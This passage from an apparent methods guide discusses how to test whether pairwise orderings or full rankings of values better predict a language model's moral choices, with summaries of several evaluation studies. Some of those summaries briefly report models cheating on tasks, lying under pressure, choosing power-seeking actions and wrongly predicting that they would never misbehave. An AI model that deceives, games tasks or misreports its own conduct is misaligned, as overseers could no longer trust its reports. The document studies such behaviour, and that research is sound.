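2. The bystander can also save both children at the same cost. Saving only one may now be wrong, and the explanation should mention that saving the second child costs nothing extra.
3. Saving both would cost the bystander's life, while saving one would still cost both arms. Saving only one should be permissible again. If the model still calls it wrong, the equal cost was not the real reason for its earlier answer.
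4. The costs are equal again, but the bystander has already refused to save both. Saving one should at least be permissible, and a model that tells the bystander to save neither has made the mistake that Pummer identifies in the fourth step of Horton's problem.

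## Finding out which format predicts choices in new scenarios

When a pairwise ordering and a full ranking disagree, a tester can check which one better predicts the model's choices in new scenarios. For a fair test, the tester collects both orderings from the same model, with the same options, wording and reasoning settings. The tester also needs held-out scenarios, some with two actions and some with several, and a way to score the predictions.

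An ordering of the six actions in the software dilemma can't predict what the model will choose in a hospital scenario. The tester therefore has to order values that recur across scenarios, such as care and fairness, and match each action in a new scenario to one of them. The tester then predicts that the model will choose the action whose value ranks highest. If an action serves several values, the tester needs a rule for combining them, and should fix that rule in advance and use it for both formats.

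The held-out scenarios also have to be properly new. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the LitmusValues test in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* They had a model write ten dilemmas from each of 1,040 short questions, then sampled 3,000 of those dilemmas. A random split would put dilemmas from the same question on both sides, so it is safer to split by question and keep all the dilemmas from each question together.

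The simplest score is accuracy, the share of scenarios predicted correctly. *Log loss* also accounts for confidence. It is −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the option the model chose. If the predicted probability that the model will pick care over fairness is 60%, the loss is 0.51 when it picks care and 0.92 when it picks fairness. If the predicted probability is 95%, the losses are 0.05 and 3.0.

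An ordering doesn't give probabilities, so the tester has to use fitted strengths, from a Bradley-Terry model for the pairs and a Plackett-Luce model for the rankings. Choices in the scenarios may be noisier than the answers used to fit these strengths. The tester can correct for this by fitting one scaling factor per format on a set of practice scenarios. Otherwise, a format could have a worse log loss just because its strengths were too far apart.

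No predictor can be perfect if the model's answers to the same scenario vary. If a model picks one action 80% of the time in every scenario, even someone who knew which action that was each time would predict only 80% of individual answers correctly.

### Why the winner may depend on the new question

A two-option question resembles a dilemma with two actions, while a ranking resembles a choice among more actions, at least in its first step of picking the top option. Each format may therefore best predict choices in the scenarios most like it.

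GPT-4o's choices in the study by Jotautaitė and colleagues show how this could happen. Always predicting care would have beaten always predicting fairness when the model chose between only those two actions, but would have done slightly worse when it chose among all six. This isn't a real test, because the orderings came from the same choices. Fixed rankings within each dilemma could produce both results, so matching the format to the task might help even without a menu effect.

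Some prediction targets differ from the original questions more than a longer menu does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether its rankings, which came from seven models' choices between possible outcomes and predicted held-out pairs so well, also predicted effort. The researchers asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so the rankings didn't predict effort. When the researchers just urged the models to do well, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time, which shows that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

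Open-ended questions are a less extreme change. *Utility Engineering* asked models questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, without listing the options. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Utilities fitted to pairwise choices can evidently predict choices among many options, but the example isn't a moral one and the study had no full rankings to compare.

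### What the existing studies compare

No published study seems to have tested whether pairwise orderings or full rankings of the same moral options better predict a model's choices in new scenarios. *Incoherent Values?* asked GPT-5.5 to compare seven versions of a statement in pairs and also to rank all seven, but the researchers used the answers to remove badly written sets. The versions in each set differed only in how much of one desirable feature they had. The researchers kept a set only if the ranking matched the intended order exactly and at least 95% of the pairwise answers also matched it, so the two formats agree on the remaining sets by design.

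*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) tested whether the values obtained by different methods of questioning a model correlated with the model's ratings of actions in scenarios. The researchers generated ten scenarios for each survey question about a value, with actions that reflect opposing views. A tester could adapt this design by adding full rankings to the methods and replacing the ratings with choices.

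The rest of the evidence is indirect. Chiu and colleagues compared two rankings of sixteen values for each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One ranking came from 1,200 abstract questions, such as whether privacy or truthfulness is more important to uphold. The other came from the models' choices in the 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether an AI system should report that another AI has been faking results in promising medical research. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth in the abstract questions and first in the dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude.

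The minus signs are weak evidence of an inverse relationship, because two unrelated rankings of sixteen items would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as Claude's about 23% of the time. But the rankings clearly lack a strong positive relationship. Both came from forced choices between two options, so the difference between pairs and lists can't be the reason. The change from value names to detailed stories is a likelier cause.

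Chiu and colleagues also tested whether values predict risky behaviour. The actions that models chose were 78% less likely to involve power seeking if those actions were associated with truthfulness, and 98% more likely to involve a privacy violation if they were associated with care. This is weak evidence that values predict risky behaviour, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks of the same actions. The figures may mostly reflect how the dilemmas were written.

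A better test used HarmBench, which measures how well models resist harmful requests. Across 28 models, those that put privacy higher in the dilemmas tended to be safer on HarmBench (a correlation of 0.51), and those that put care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the sixteen values had statistically significant correlations, compared with about one expected by chance. But many of the models belong to the same families, so there are fewer than 28 independent cases. The correlations also compare models with each other rather than predicting what one model will do in a new dilemma.

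Mahajan and colleagues found a closer match when they allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions, while keeping the values and dilemmas the same. This shows that how the questions are asked can matter a great deal. When these answers were allowed, more capable models tended to show a closer match, with a correlation of 0.58 across the sixteen models that had capability scores.

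The researchers then put each model's own ranking into its instructions and told it to choose the action backed by the highest-ranked value. This rarely brought the choices closer to the ranking, and for the Claude models it made the match worse. If a model doesn't reliably follow a ranking of sixteen values when told to, a tester shouldn't expect the same ranking to predict its choices very well.

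In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on a values questionnaire with the values in the actions they chose. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write actions reflecting ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Ten models then answered 15,000 questions, each with four actions to choose from. The models also completed a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate how much they resemble the people in forty short portraits. The correlation between the questionnaire scores and the values in the chosen actions averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people.

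With only ten values, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over ten models doesn't narrow this range much because the models were so alike. Any two models' choice profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. A tester should therefore check whether an ordering taken from a different model predicts the target model's choices just as well. If so, the ordering has captured what models have in common.

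### Separating format from wording

Huang and colleagues changed three things between the questionnaire and the scenarios. They replaced ratings with choices, replaced general portraits with concrete actions, and increased the number of options from one to four. Any of these changes could cause a weak correlation.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares yes-or-no questions about principles with choices between two options in a specific situation. One of the general questions is whether people put looks ahead of money when choosing a partner. In the specific version, the model plays Peter and says which of two women he likes. Because the first question is about people in general and the second is about one invented man, a perfectly consistent model could answer them differently. The average gap between the general and specific answers was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and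 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but we can't tell how much of this came from the format.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) kept the wording the same and used 5,144 situations, each with two or five possible responses. A model first rated every response separately and later chose between the same responses in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Among the 17 model versions that gave enough usable answers, the median score was 0.73, where always choosing the higher-rated response would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. The median was 0.62 for long social situations with five responses, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the three other sets.

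These predictions were about the same situations, not new ones, so they show how much is lost when only the format changes. With a score of 0.73, the two formats can still disagree substantially. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons.

Chetvergov and colleagues also had the models write their own answers to the situations, and used other programs to identify the values in them. The ordering of values in the pairwise choices had a median correlation of 0.73 with the ordering in the ratings, but only 0.50 with the ordering in the written answers. This comparison is exploratory, because the programs failed to find values in more of the answers than the researchers' own standard allowed. If later studies confirm the result, someone who wants to predict the advice a model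 writes should test the ordering on written advice.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) varied the format and the amount of detail separately. They measured how often twelve models or model versions did things such as giving in to pushback, cheating on a task or lying under pressure, in many situations. They also asked the models to predict this behaviour, either by estimating how often they would do something in one situation or by saying which of two situations they would do it in more often. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour.

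| What the model saw | Estimate for one situation | Choice between two situations |
|---|---|---|
| A general description | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Comparing situations helped when the descriptions were general, but not when the models were given the exact questions. (One of the nine evaluations had no comparisons based on general descriptions, but excluding it hardly changes the result.) When models estimated their own behaviour from a general description, they often answered that they would never misbehave. Every situation then gets the same score, so the situations can't be ordered. A comparison forces the models to put one situation above the other. Ranking a whole list would also force an ordering, so the benefit may not be specific to pairs.

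Blandfort and Pawar also found that the successful predictions reflected little that was specific to each model. When the models saw the exact questions and predicted how capable AI agents in general would behave, the correlation was 0.28, slightly higher than when they predicted their own behaviour. The average behaviour of the other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53.

To separate format from wording in moral orderings, a tester can build four orderings of the same values:

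| | Value names | Actions in scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Two at a time | Is privacy or care more important? | Which of these two actions should the manager take? |
| All together | Rank these values. | Rank these actions. |

All four orderings then predict the model's choices in the same held-out scenarios. If the top two predict better than the bottom two, pairs have an advantage whatever the wording. If the right-hand column predicts better, concrete wording helps. Pairs might also predict better in only one column, much as comparisons helped Blandfort and Pawar's models only when the descriptions were general.

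### Predicting choices that combine several considerations

Most real decisions involve more than one value on each side. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgements of single acts predict their judgements of combinations. Ten models first chose the morally better of two people who had each done one thing. The researchers used these choices to calculate Elo ratings for 229 acts. The models then compared people who had each done two things, such as a great kindness and a minor wrong, which gave ratings for 160 combinations.

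The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of their combinations. This is good support for predicting a choice by adding the strengths of the values on each side. But the combinations ranged from two extreme virtues to two extreme wrongs, and almost any rule that counts both acts will get the easy comparisons right.

The errors also had a pattern. On average, the models rated someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong 35 Elo points higher than someone with two minor virtues, although the sums of the single-act ratings were nearly equal. A 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time. All ten models showed this tendency, so simple addition will repeat the mistake in scenarios of this type. Zhang and colleagues used pairwise choices at both stages, so their study can't show whether full rankings of the acts would have predicted the combinations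 better.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) estimated the weights directly from choices in complete scenarios. Models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four qualities such as safety and durability. The qualities' weights, fitted to 400 problems, correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices in 100 new ones.

Freedman and Toni also asked the models to name the quality that mattered most in each choice. The answer matched the quality with the largest fitted influence only 61% of the time. Even 61% is less impressive than it looks, because at most three of the four qualities could favour the chosen option. The choices weren't moral dilemmas, but the result suggests that a tester with enough resources should learn a model's priorities from its choices in whole scenarios, not just from the qualities it names as important.

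Abels and colleagues did the reverse, fitting preferences only to answers from a separate set of questions and using them to predict outcomes in the last round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were most consistently off for the model's own earnings. Preferences measured in one setting can therefore give biased predictions in another, and repeating the original questions won't correct the bias.

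Averaging can also produce a ranking that a model never gives in any single set of answers. Wasson and colleagues asked five models about moral violations at six levels of severity, with the options in two orders. After averaging all twelve sets of answers, four of the models had clear and very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the twelve sets. It could still predict most individual pairs, since seven violations can be ranked in 5,040 ways and a single swap prevents an exact match. But a tester should check the predictions at each level of severity. A mixture of several orderings is also worth testing, since Chawla and colleagues found that it could improve predictions of held-out pairs.

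### A worked design with sixteen values

Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so asking about each pair five times in each order takes 1,200 questions. The abstract test by Chiu and colleagues was the same size, but it used five different wordings instead of repeating one, which also shows how much the wording matters.

To compare the formats fairly, the tester should use the same number of tokens, the units of text that developers pay for, on each. Suppose a pairwise question and its answer take 60 tokens, and a ranking of all sixteen values takes 240. The 1,200 questions then use 72,000 tokens, which is enough for 300 rankings with the list shuffled each time. Each pair of values appears in all 300 rankings but only ten pairwise questions, although the comparisons within a ranking aren't independent. If the model reasons before answering, using 200 extra tokens per pair and 2,000 per ranking,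 the 1,200 questions use 312,000 tokens, which is enough for only about 140 rankings.

Testing on held-out scenarios will probably take more queries than eliciting either ordering, because only the scenarios in which exactly one ordering is right help to tell them apart. Suppose that, on the same scenarios, one ordering predicts 72% of the model's choices and the other predicts 69%, and that exactly one is right in 15% of them. The better ordering alone is then right in 9% of scenarios, and the worse one alone in 6%.

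Let d be the share of scenarios in which only one ordering is right, and g the gap in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of scenarios needed is approximately

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g².

With d = 0.15 and g = 0.03, this is (0.759 + 0.324)² / 0.0009, or about 1,300 scenarios. Testing each ordering on a separate set of scenarios would take about 3,600 per set. A five-point gap would need only about 470 shared scenarios. A three-point gap would need about 2,600 if one ordering were right and the other wrong on 30% of them.

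The calculation assumes the scenarios are independent, so several dilemmas written from the same idea, or repeated answers to one dilemma, don't count as separate scenarios.

A smaller test is possible for two-option scenarios in which each action stands for one value. The orderings make different predictions in these scenarios only for pairs of values that they rank in opposite order. If the scenarios cover all 120 pairs equally and the predictions differ in 15% of them, the orderings reverse 18 pairs, which is a Kendall's tau of 0.70. The tester can write about 200 scenarios for those 18 pairs and skip the rest. The better ordering should be right in about 60% of the 200. This test doesn't measure overall accuracy, and if the results vary a lot from pair to pair, 18 pairs may be too few for a firm conclusion however many scenarios the tester writes.

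The tester needs separate scenarios for longer menus to find out whether one format predicts better with two options and the other with five. The test compares the accuracy gap between the formats at each length. Detecting a three-point change in that gap would take about 2,600 scenarios at each length, if one ordering is right and the other wrong on 15% of them, as before.

### Which format to use and what to report

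Until someone runs this test on moral scenarios, the safest approach is to collect the ordering in a format close to its intended use.

| Intended use | Format to try first |
|---|---|
| Predicting a choice between two actions | Pairwise choices between actions in similar scenarios |
| Predicting a choice from several actions | First choices from menus of about the same length |
| Predicting how a model will rank a user's list | Full rankings of lists of about the same length |
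| Ordering hundreds of cases | Pairwise choices, checked for consistency within and between runs |
| Describing which values a model endorses | Either format with value names, with ties allowed |

Pokharel and colleagues favour pairs for long lists of cases because each prompt is short and each judgement is simple. These practical advantages don't show that the resulting order predicts choices better. The last use in the table supports claims about what the model endorses, but not about what it will do.

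A prediction test should report the accuracy and log loss of both orderings at each menu length, with a confidence interval for the difference between them. It should also report the share of scenarios in which only one ordering was right, because a small difference can mean either that the orderings are nearly identical or that they fail on different scenarios. It also helps to report the accuracy of an ordering from a different model and the highest accuracy possible given how much the model's own answers vary.

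The report should also state how the tester matched actions to values, how many tokens each format used, and how many answers were refusals or ties. The tester should score both orderings on the same scenarios, including those where one ordering makes no prediction. In a two-option scenario, a missing prediction can count as half right, the average score for a random guess.
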